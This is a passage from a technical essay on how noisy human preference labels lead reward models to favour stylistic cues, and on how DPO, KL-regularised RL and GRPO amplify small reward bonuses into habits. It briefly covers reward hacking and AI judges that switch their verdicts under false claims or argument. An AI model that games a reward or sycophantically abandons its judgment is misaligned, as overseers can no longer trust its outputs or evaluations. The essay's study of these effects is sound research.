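Raters are least reliable when two responses are about equally good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response "much better" chose it again 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for "slightly better". Those rates come from only 46 and 29 comparisons. GPT-4's relabelling of HH-RLHF showed the same pattern in a larger sample. GPT-4 matched 95.6 percent of the original labels where the reward models most strongly supported them, but only 54.4 percent where the models scored the two responses nearly equally. In one such pair, a user wanted help with a running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested the user, and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted.

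The Bradley-Terry formula shows why style has the most influence on pairs with evenly matched content. If a small flourish adds 0.2 to a response's score, it raises the response's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent when the content is evenly matched, but only from 95.3 to 96.1 percent when the content already puts the response 3 points ahead.

The order of the responses seems to have influenced raters more when their preference was slight. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the raters' average slightly favoured the second response on 18.5 percent of tasks and the first on 14.8 percent, so the second won 56 percent of the slight preferences. It won only 52 percent of the stronger ones. The second response may have come from a stronger model more often, but then it should have won at least as large a share of the stronger preferences.

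Chance associations between style and winning are also most likely in close pairs. If raters choose almost at random, the content explains little about which response won, and a heading or stock phrase may happen to appear in the winning response more often than not.

Such pairs are common, partly because developers often sample both responses from the same model. Wang and colleagues found that most HH-RLHF pairs show only a weak preference, even though Anthropic had left out comparisons where workers gave the weakest available rating. Anthropic also found that its reward model was less accurate when both responses scored highly. If raters also find it harder to compare two good responses, incidental features may decide more comparisons as models improve.

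### Preferences made up on the spot

A rater may have no preference before being asked for one. Some raters then give an answer with no opinion behind it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form an opinion while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that both are common in the data used to train language models.

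Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of human scores for model responses, for cases where one person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers relied on their own reading of each case to classify it, and the 10 for the greeting could also be a slip.

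Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7 percent of these comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version.

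These inconsistencies did not cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, though we can't tell from the flips which label was right. The gap in scores may be partly mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all the inconsistencies, because they persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

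The study covers scores for single items, many of them about harm, so it can't show how often raters invent a preference between two writing styles. They seem likely to do so when both answers are adequate.

### Real differences of taste

Raters sometimes disagree without anyone making an error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that raters often differed over length, format, style and whether the model should have refused. Raters as a group tend to favour longer responses, but individuals often disagree about how long a given response should be, so the same labels can contain both a shared bias and considerable individual variation.

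*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined a sample of HH-RLHF and traced some unreliable labels to raters who weighed helpfulness and harmlessness differently. In other pairs, both responses were harmful or false, and raters had to pick one at random because they had no "both are bad" option. Agreement also varied by subject in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, where experts agreed more about law (a kappa of 0.503) than about the arts (0.348).

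Tastes can also differ between groups but be stable within each one. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries in the SummEval dataset. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not guessing, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the AI judge's scores did. A developer would therefore train on different preferences depending on which panel they hired. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random disagreement because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

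### Are AI judges less noisy or only more consistent?

AI judges agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on almost 80 percent of pairs, with ties allowed, while AI annotators agreed on more than 90 percent. AI judges are also more consistent when they judge the same item twice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and human annotators each assessed the same 50 papers twice for *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), the model's two rounds matched more closely than the humans' did. But according to the study, a model can repeat the same bias each time.

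There is some evidence that AI judges are less noisy as well. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people assess 900 responses, about five per response, and compared their scores with those of OpenAI's o3. It measured agreement with alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, and 0.320 between a typical person and the average of the others. Averaging removes some of each person's random error, so o3 was closer to the raters' common judgment than most raters were.

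An LLM judge may also match human labels poorly because the labels themselves are noisy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between AI and humans was lower on tasks where humans agreed less with each other.

Wenbin Wu tested whether AI judges stick to their own choices. Fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, each compared 200 HH-RLHF pairs and gave reasons. The next message calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1 to 33 percent of the time. When the first answer contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Some judges had apparently caught the false claim by rereading their own reasons, though six models still caught it nearly every time without them.

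Open pressure was far more effective at changing the model's choice. When the message stated that choice correctly but argued that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91.4 percent of the time. Nobody argues with the judge in ordinary labelling, so these figures do not measure its error rate. Wu also reports that weak preferences were the easiest to reverse, but the study counts a preference as weak if it contradicts the human label. Human labels are so noisy that this is a poor guide to how sure the model was.

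AI judges also share many of their mistakes. Three judges in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, but the best of them had a correlation of only 0.33 with the human ranking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges chose personalised responses much more often than the users did.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, n judges with that correlation are worth n/(1 + (n - 1) × 0.21) independent ones, so the ten are worth about 3.5. However many judges a developer adds, they are never worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8, independent ones. If AI judges share a bias toward a stylistic habit, adding more of them will do little to remove that bias from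 the labels.

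## What a reward model learns from noisy labels

Agreement rates imply that about a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF favour the wrong response. With that many errors, a reward model learns less about content and can learn to reward words and formats that appear more often in the preferred responses only by chance.

### How noise weakens the content signal

The formula that Xu and colleagues use for flipped labels becomes simpler if every pair has the same flip rate, e. Where attentive raters would prefer response A with probability p, the recorded labels then favour A with probability

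e + (1 - 2e)p

At e = 0.25, a 90 percent preference looks like a 70 percent preference. Statisticians call this weakening attenuation.

A reward model that fits its labels perfectly sets the score gap between two responses to the log-odds of the recorded preference, log(p/(1 - p)), where p is the share of labels favoring the first response. If 90 percent of accurate labels favor that response, the gap is 2.20. Flipping a random 25 percent of the labels lowers the recorded preference to 70 percent and the gap to 0.85. At that noise rate, even a unanimous preference would be recorded as 75 percent, so no gap can exceed 1.10.

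Noise shrinks weak preferences less than strong ones, so a slight but real preference for a stylistic habit gains a little weight relative to content. If raters choose an answer that opens with "Great question" 55 percent of the time, the noisy labels favor it 52.5 percent of the time, and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10. The content gap shrinks more, so the opener's gap rises from 9 percent of the content gap to 12 percent.

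Random flips can't create a preference. If p is 0.5, the recorded preference is also 0.5, whatever e is. They also don't reverse a preference on average, as long as e is below 0.5. They mainly make each label less informative. To measure a weak preference equally well, a developer needs 1/(1 - 2e)^2 times as many labels, which is four times at e = 0.25.

### How a word can earn credit by luck

Chance associations are easiest to see in a toy model that gives each word its own score, based only on how often the word appears in the winning response. Suppose a word appears in only one of the two responses in 400 pairs, and the labels are coin flips. The word's true log-odds of winning are zero, but the estimate has a standard error of 2/sqrt(400), or 0.1. Among 5,000 such words, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.7 standard errors above zero, at 0.37, which corresponds to winning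 59 percent of the time. The lowest will be a penalty of about the same size.

Four hundred pairs is realistic. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training pairs, so a word that appears in one response in 800 would appear in only one of the two responses in about 400 pairs. Chance affects rarer words more. The standard error is 0.4 with 25 pairs and 0.01 with 40,000, so a developer who collects enough labels can nearly eliminate chance errors for common words.

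Label noise makes the accidents matter more by shrinking the content signal, not by making the accidents larger. Suppose content gives one response a 90 percent chance of winning in each of the 400 pairs, and the model estimates the effects of content and of the word together. With clean labels, the standard error of the word's effect is 0.17, or 8 percent of the content gap. At e = 0.25, the standard error falls to 0.11, but the content gap shrinks even more, so the standard error is 13 percent of the gap.

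Real reward models start from a language model that already represents meaning, tone and layout, rather than keeping a separate score for each word. Credit for a word favored by chance can therefore spread to its synonyms or to the kind of answer in which it tends to appear. Reward models also usually train for only one or a few passes through the data, which limits how closely they fit its chance patterns. The toy model shows the extent of these patterns in a set of labels, but not how much of them a neural network will learn.

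Counts from the HH-RLHF dataset show how hard it can be to tell chance patterns in the labels from the labelers' actual preferences. The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines a reward model built from GPT-J, an old language model, and trained on this dataset. The post uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a made-up address scored worse than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

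A commenter then counted strings in the training pairs. When only one response contained "https://", that response won 199 times and lost 940 times. The log-odds are -1.55, about 20 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain the result. Responses with "I don't know" won 165 times and lost 230, which gives log-odds of -0.33. Among 5,000 meaningless phrases, the one with the worst record would do at least as badly by chance, so this count would be strong evidence only if the phrase had been chosen in advance. The effect is probably real anyway, because raters have an obvious reason to dislike "I don't know". They have no obvious reason to like or dislike a word like "delve", so the same count for that word would not be enough to show a real effect.

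### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Wenbin Wu measured how label noise affects real reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of HH-RLHF pairs, chosen at random, before training. One set of models started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a network with 86 million parameters, and another from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion. Wu repeated each condition with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma, and tested every model on the same 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

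The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. According to Wu's fitted curves, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3 percent of labels were swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6 percent were. If a model fitted its labels perfectly, a small gap would halve at 25 percent and a gap of 2.2 at about 19 percent, according to the attenuation formula. DeBERTa's margin fell faster than that and Gemma's more slowly, so the formula is only a rough guide to how neural networks behave. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models of different designs are too few to establish a trend.

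Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent and 4.5 points with 30 percent, and it did not reach chance until 50 percent. The drops were small because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips attenuate the gap between scores without changing its direction. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss a large loss of signal.

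Individual judgments also changed, even though accuracy stayed stable. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the model's preferred response changed in 11 percent of test pairs, but these changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced. With 30 percent swapped, it changed in 20 percent of pairs. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two runs on clean labels, because training is partly random. With 50 percent swapped, the models were almost never confident. Confident correct predictions fell from 39 percent of the total with clean labels to almost none, while confident wrong predictions did not increase.

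Wu also reversed labels selectively, either on the 30 percent of pairs with the largest margins (clear pairs) or on the 30 percent with the smallest (close pairs). Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal for both architectures. DeBERTa's preferred response changed in 40 percent of test pairs, almost as many as when Wu swapped half of all labels at random. Reversing the clear pairs did much less harm, with changes in 23 percent. This is surprising, because a reward model should learn more about quality from clear pairs. The result matters for stylistic tics because human raters are least reliable on close pairs. But raters who guess on close pairs still get about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed every one, so the experiment resembles a consistent bias on close pairs more than ordinary noise.

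The last test was best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N candidate responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each corrupted DeBERTa or Gemma model to choose among up to 64 of them, and graded the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection with a clean model improved the grade by 0.335, but selection with a model from the 50 percent condition did no better than a random pick.

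Every corrupted model nonetheless gave its chosen response a higher score as N increased. Any scorer would, even one that assigns random numbers, because the maximum of a larger group tends to be higher. No person judged the selected responses. The grades measure only how closely each model's choices match those of a clean reward model, which has the errors and length bias of HH-RLHF's original labels.

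Full training may be more sensitive to noise than accuracy figures imply. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10 percent increase in flipped preferences reduced the trained model's win rate by 30 percent.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* provides a second test of added noise. The researchers trained a reward model from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from -3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with random draws from the whole scale. A random draw reverses the preference three times in seven, so replacing 25 percent of the labels reverses about 11 percent of all labels. They measured accuracy on two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench's hard comparisons pair a plain correct response with a more elaborate wrong one, and its easy comparisons do the reverse.

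| Labels replaced | RewardBench | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 41.8% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 43.0% | 85.7% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 34.6% | 88.6% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 37.1% | 54.2% |

The paper describes performance at 25 percent noise as matching the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by almost four points. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, so errors are less likely to average out than in HH-RLHF.

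In another condition, the researchers moved labels one level up or down, with equal probability. When they moved every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6 percent, slightly above the clean result. At lower rates of the same noise, accuracy fell as low as 80.8 percent, so a gap of a few points between two of these runs may mean little. Because the errors had no consistent direction, the test doesn't show how errors that lean one way would affect accuracy, although *Beyond Binary Preferences* presents the result as robustness to systematic errors.

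### Noise and the pull towards length

Wu's results suggest that noisy labels push reward models towards a common habit of giving longer responses higher scores. Across the test responses, the correlation between score and length was 0.16 for the clean models, 0.22 with 10 or 20 percent of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30 percent swapped. If noise only produced chance associations, each noisy dataset should push its reward model towards different habits.

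At 50 percent noise, where the labels contain no information about quality, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched near zero. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, peaked there at 0.39. Wu describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but that combines two different measures, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The ordinary correlation does rise as noise increases to 30 percent, however, and the models trained on pure noise still tended to score longer responses higher.

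Length may be a default cue. A pretrained network can detect it easily, and when the labels carry little information about content, length may be the main cue left. The ordering could also be due to chance. All the scores are near zero, so if the preferred responses happened to be slightly longer, that might be enough to determine the order. In that case, some random seeds should have produced a preference for short responses. Wu gives one correlation for each level of corruption rather than one for each seed, so the results don't rule out either explanation.

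The last row of the table above also hints that the model leans towards elaborate style by default. With every label random, its accuracy was 54 percent in the easy comparisons, where the correct response was the more elaborate one, and 37 percent in the hard comparisons, where it was the plainer one. Both should have been 50 percent. In the rest of the table, the influence of style doesn't increase steadily with noise, since the difference between easy and hard comparisons widened at 50 percent noise and narrowed at 75 percent.

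A default preference shared by reward models would complicate the noise explanation. Two developers with independent, noisy labels could both end up with long, heavily formatted answers, even if neither trained on the other's outputs. Fresh labels would then reproduce the tic, just as they would if raters really liked it. A shared default could explain length and perhaps headings and lists, but it is harder to see why any network would prefer "delve" by default.

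In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide larger-scale evidence that reliance on style is a stage of learning. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as labels. The winning answers tended to be longer and to contain more formatting marks. The models' predictions followed both features more closely than the votes did, but this excess tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

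Early in training, the models picked the preferred answer 82 percent of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57 percent of the time when it was the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same while the second rose slowly. The models had quickly learned that longer answers are usually preferred, and most of the remaining training went to learning the exceptions. Later versions also selected shorter responses in best-of-N tests.

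Noise may keep a model at that early stage for longer. At e = 0.25, four noisy labels are about as useful as one clean label for detecting a weak preference, so a noisy dataset behaves like a smaller one. This is an inference from the attenuation formula, since Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the amount of noise. The effect would explain why a reward model trained on a modest set of noisy human labels relies on length more than its raters do.

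### Do similar reward models favour different words?

Length is only one cue a reward model can learn, and word choice is another. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested which words ten open reward models favour. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer, about 128,000 tokens for models descended from Llama 3 and 256,000 for those descended from Gemma.

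The models' top-ranked answers differed markedly. Of two models from the same developer, the one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and ranked "sonder", a word John Koenig coined in 2012, near the top. The one built from Llama ranked "freedom" first. In a second test, the ten models ranked thousands of Wikipedia topics as the greatest thing, person or concept. "Unconditional love" came first for five of them, "Sports bra" for another, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, agreement between the models averaged 0.55, and their agreement with a large collection of human votes was only 0.29.

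Odd winners like "sonder" may reflect chance associations, but most of these models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. For the "greatest" question, this relationship was statistically significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. If the tendency holds in longer answers, it would work against rare words such as "delve". However, one-word answers to a question about greatness differ greatly from the prose that users complain about, and the ten models differed in training data and method as well as in base model.

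In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same preference data and settings. They compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The Llama models ranked the achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, and the relationship words lower.

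The language models already had this difference before reward training, so preference labels did not cause it. Christian and colleagues asked the original Llama and Gemma models the same questions and found the same split in the probabilities the models assigned to the words. The split appeared both in the assistants and in the versions trained only to predict text.

Training on preferences narrowed the gap but did not reliably close it. With about 77,000 pairs, most of the narrowing happened in the first third of training, and then the gap stopped shrinking. The Llama and Gemma models needed roughly 100,000 pairs or more to come close together, and even 100,000 did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method that deliberately preserves the language model's abilities.

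Reward models trained on the same labels can favour different words, and the best-documented cause is the language model they start from. Developers' models can therefore end up with distinctive vocabularies even without chance differences in their labels. Noise could still help these inherited preferences survive, since noisier labels should take longer to override them. If noise itself creates the preferences, one base model trained on two independent samples of labels will acquire two different sets of favourite words. Christian and colleagues kept the random seeds fixed and compared base models, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

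### When reward models value style more than people do

A reward model could favor a feature simply because its raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to tone that feature down. Because the model had written both versions, the chosen feature was the main difference between them. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote became the human label. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

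On average, the exaggerated feature had a correlation of -0.12 with the human choice and +0.36 with the reward models' choice. People were slightly less likely to choose the response with the exaggerated feature, while the models were more likely to choose it. Noise in the human votes would pull the first figure towards zero, so it may explain some of the difference in strength, but not the opposite signs. These correlations come from the rewritten pairs, where little else varied, and do not describe the labels the models were trained on.

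The averages hide large differences between features. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people usually did too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had a list, that response won 65.5 percent of the time, which is too often to be chance unless very few pairs differed this way. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4 percent of the time. That slight advantage could come from a weak preference for jargon, from jargon appearing more often in better answers, or from chance.

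Of the features in this study, jargon best fits the noise explanation, which requires a small preference in the labels and a much larger one in the scores. Jargon is also the feature most like the formal vocabulary that language models overuse. But all four reward models shared the same training data, so a chance pattern in that data could have affected all of them. Chance would be an unlikely cause if reward models trained on unrelated labels favored jargon in the same way.

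### Correcting the loss for noise

A developer who knows the flip rate can allow for it in training. Take the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, and write L(recorded) for its value with the label as recorded and L(reversed) for its value with the label turned round. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, replaces the ordinary loss with

robust loss = [(1 - e) × L(recorded) - e × L(reversed)]/(1 - 2e)

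Averaged over random flips, the formula equals the loss on the true label. The recorded label is right with probability 1 - e and wrong with probability e. If we weight the two cases by these probabilities, the terms for the wrong label cancel and the terms for the true label add up to its loss. The same formula works for a separate reward model.

At e = 0.25, the robust loss is 1.5 × L(recorded) - 0.5 × L(reversed). If the recorded labels for a pair favour A 70 percent of the time, training settles on a probability of 0.9 for A, which reverses the weakening caused by label noise. An older variant called conservative DPO weights the two losses by 1 - e and e and adds them, instead of subtracting one from the other. It stops widening the score gap once the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 - e. This prevents overconfidence but does not restore the strength of the original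 preference.

Robust DPO removes the effect of random flips only on average across samples, but a developer trains on one sample. The luckiest of the 5,000 words won 59 percent of its pairs. The correction treats this as a 68 percent preference weakened by flips and raises the word's log-odds from 0.37 to 0.77. The log-odds for content rise by a somewhat larger factor, from 0.85 to 2.20, but the word's accidental advantage is still larger in absolute terms than before. The correction would also restore a real 55 percent preference for "Great question" to full strength, because a consistent liking among raters is part of p and not a flip.

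The method also depends on a good estimate of e, and estimates for HH-RLHF range from 10 to nearly 40 percent. If the true rate is 0.15 and the developer assumes 0.25, a 90 percent preference appears in the labels as 78 percent, but the highest figure possible at the assumed rate is 75 percent. The corrected loss then keeps falling as the scores move apart, so training pushes them further apart for as long as it continues.

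A single error rate is also wrong for most pairs. Xu and colleagues use their separate estimate for each pair to reduce the influence of labels that look wrong. If the estimated error rate is 0.25 and the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.1, the label has about a sixth of its usual influence. If the estimated rate is above 0.5, the method treats the label as reversed.

This method should help with careless labelling mistakes, but it partly relies on the model's own predictions to decide which labels are wrong. If the model already scores headings too highly, the method will treat a correct label in favour of a plain answer as an error and discount the evidence that could have corrected the bias.

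Pan and colleagues compare each label with the labels of responses that have similar meanings, then remove a fixed share of the data, choosing the examples whose labels agree least. This can remove an isolated mistake, but if raters consistently favour a stock phrase, their labels will agree with one another and stay in the data.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model itself so that it builds each score from a small number of active factors. They expect this to suppress incidental cues such as length and phrasing. The method seems better suited to suppressing weak incidental cues than strong ones, because a stylistic factor that predicts the labels well would be as useful to the model as any other.

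### Training against a known habit

A developer who already knows which habit to remove can create new training pairs that target it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to add it. The original winner remained the preferred response, so the new pairs linked the feature with losing. The researchers then trained the reward models further on these pairs and some ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

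This works whether the habit came from luck, from the base model or from raters' taste, because it adds new evidence instead of reinterpreting the old labels. Across the five features, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The drop was 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

After the extra training, disagreement with human judgment rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The models had previously favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less, so training on pairs that penalised those features moved them further from human judgment. Developers therefore need to know how much people like a feature before training against it. The method also requires a separate set of rewritten pairs for each habit, which is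 manageable for five known features but not for thousands of words that a reward model might score slightly too high by chance.

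## How training turns a small score difference into a habit

Labelling errors are random, but once a reward model has been trained on them, it gives the same text the same score every time. In the toy model above, the largest accidental bonus among 5,000 meaningless words was 0.37. Every response containing that word would earn the bonus, however many millions of responses the policy generates, so the accidental preference would affect training exactly as a real one would.

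### How much a small bonus is worth

The formula behind DPO also shows where reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads. The best possible policy is

p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective (the average score minus the KL penalty) turns it into

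β × log Z - β × (average of log(p(y)/p*(y)))

The first term is the same for every policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence of the policy from p*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical. So p* is the single best policy.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(A)/p*(B) = p0(A)/p0(B) × exp((r(A) - r(B))/β)

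If responses with and without the lucky word are otherwise equally good, the bonus multiplies the odds of using the word by exp(0.37/β), which depends heavily on β. With β at 0.1, that is exp(3.7), or about 40, so a word that the starting model used in 1 response in 1,000 appears in about 4 in 100 after training.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 0.1% |
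| 1 | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 1,600 | 62% |
| 0.02 | 100 million | over 99.9% |

A habit that is already common needs a smaller bonus to reach a given share of answers. If the starting model puts headings on 20 percent of its answers, the same bonus at β = 0.1 raises the share to 91 percent.

The word becomes more common even as the content improves. A content gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 5,000 at the same β, so the policy moves towards better answers much faster than it moves towards the word.

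Most of the 5,000 words would change little. If their accidental scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, then at β = 0.1 about 50 words would become more than ten times as likely and about 50 others less than a tenth as likely. Readers would probably notice only the words that became more likely, since a missing word is hard to see.

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and a real run may stop well before that. With one response to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, a word that appears in 1 of every 1,000 responses would appear about 31 times, so the algorithm would have few chances to reinforce it. Headings and stock openings appear thousands of times. Accidental bonuses should therefore show up more readily in layout and openings than in rare words, unless the reward model also rewards more common words related to the rare ones.

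### Why a small β leaves few answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that as the difference in score between two responses grows linearly, the ratio of their probabilities grows exponentially. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularisation, scoring 0.01 higher than another response multiplies a response's relative probability by 22,000, which in effect leaves only one answer. Even a perfect algorithm would produce this collapse, because the collapsed distribution is the optimum of the objective.

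If two responses have exactly the same score, the exponential equals 1 for any β, so their relative probability at the optimum is the same as in the starting model. An exact tie therefore creates no new habit, but it doesn't remove one the starting model already had.

Real training is less tidy, because a language model can't represent every possible distribution over texts. Dymetman demonstrates this with a small model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match and 0 otherwise, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model chooses each token based only on the previous one, which makes it hard to match the last token to the first except by repeating one token throughout.

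At β = 0.5, the trained policy still spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At 0.2, it put 97 percent on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of those three. The reward for that sequence was no higher than for the other correct ones. The same small model could have stayed much closer to the starting model's mix of correct answers, but it would have been less accurate, and when β is small the loss in accuracy outweighs the benefit of staying close.

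Some recent work recommends dropping the KL penalty, which sets β to zero. Any consistent bonus then keeps reinforcing the habit until it is universal or training stops, as happened with the shorter wordings in Clark and colleagues' experiment. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that an answer receives less reward as it becomes more common.

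Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an ordinary assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against a reward model on 10,000 real user prompts and measured how much variety its answers lost. Its score on a test that counts meaningfully different answers to the same question fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Even without this extra training, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked for one place to buy a leather wallet.

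A policy can settle on fewer ideas without using stock phrases much more often, so this kind of collapse is different from a stylistic tic. The variety of four-word sequences in the 8B model's answers fell only slightly, from 93.9 to 92.8 percent, and in the 70B model it rose.

### Dividing by the spread of the scores

Up to this point a small bonus has had a small effect unless β was small too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that many developers now use, can break that link. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and computes each one's advantage:

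advantage = (score - group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Take four responses with scores of 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.504. The mean is 0.501 and the standard deviation is 0.00173, so the advantages are -0.58, -0.58, -0.58 and +1.73. The advantages would be the same if the last response had scored 4.5, a lead a thousand times as large. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.000001 barely changes these advantages.

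*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per group, the division keeps only which one scored higher. Whether the lead is 0.004 or 4, the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets -1.

The division also changes the calculation with β. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the advantage replaces the raw score in the exponent of the best policy at each round of GRPO. Suppose only a heading affects the score, and half the responses have one. Their advantages are +1 with a heading and -1 without, whether the heading is worth 1 point or 0.004. At β = 0.1, the odds of a heading rise by a factor of exp(20), nearly 500 million, relative to the starting model. Without the division, a bonus of 0.004 would raise them by 4 percent.

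That is an extreme case, because responses to a real prompt usually differ in content as well, and those differences increase the standard deviation. Li and colleagues describe a score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when the true differences within a group are large. But when the responses are about equally good, most of the variation in their scores is noise, and the division enlarges it to the same size as a real difference in another group.

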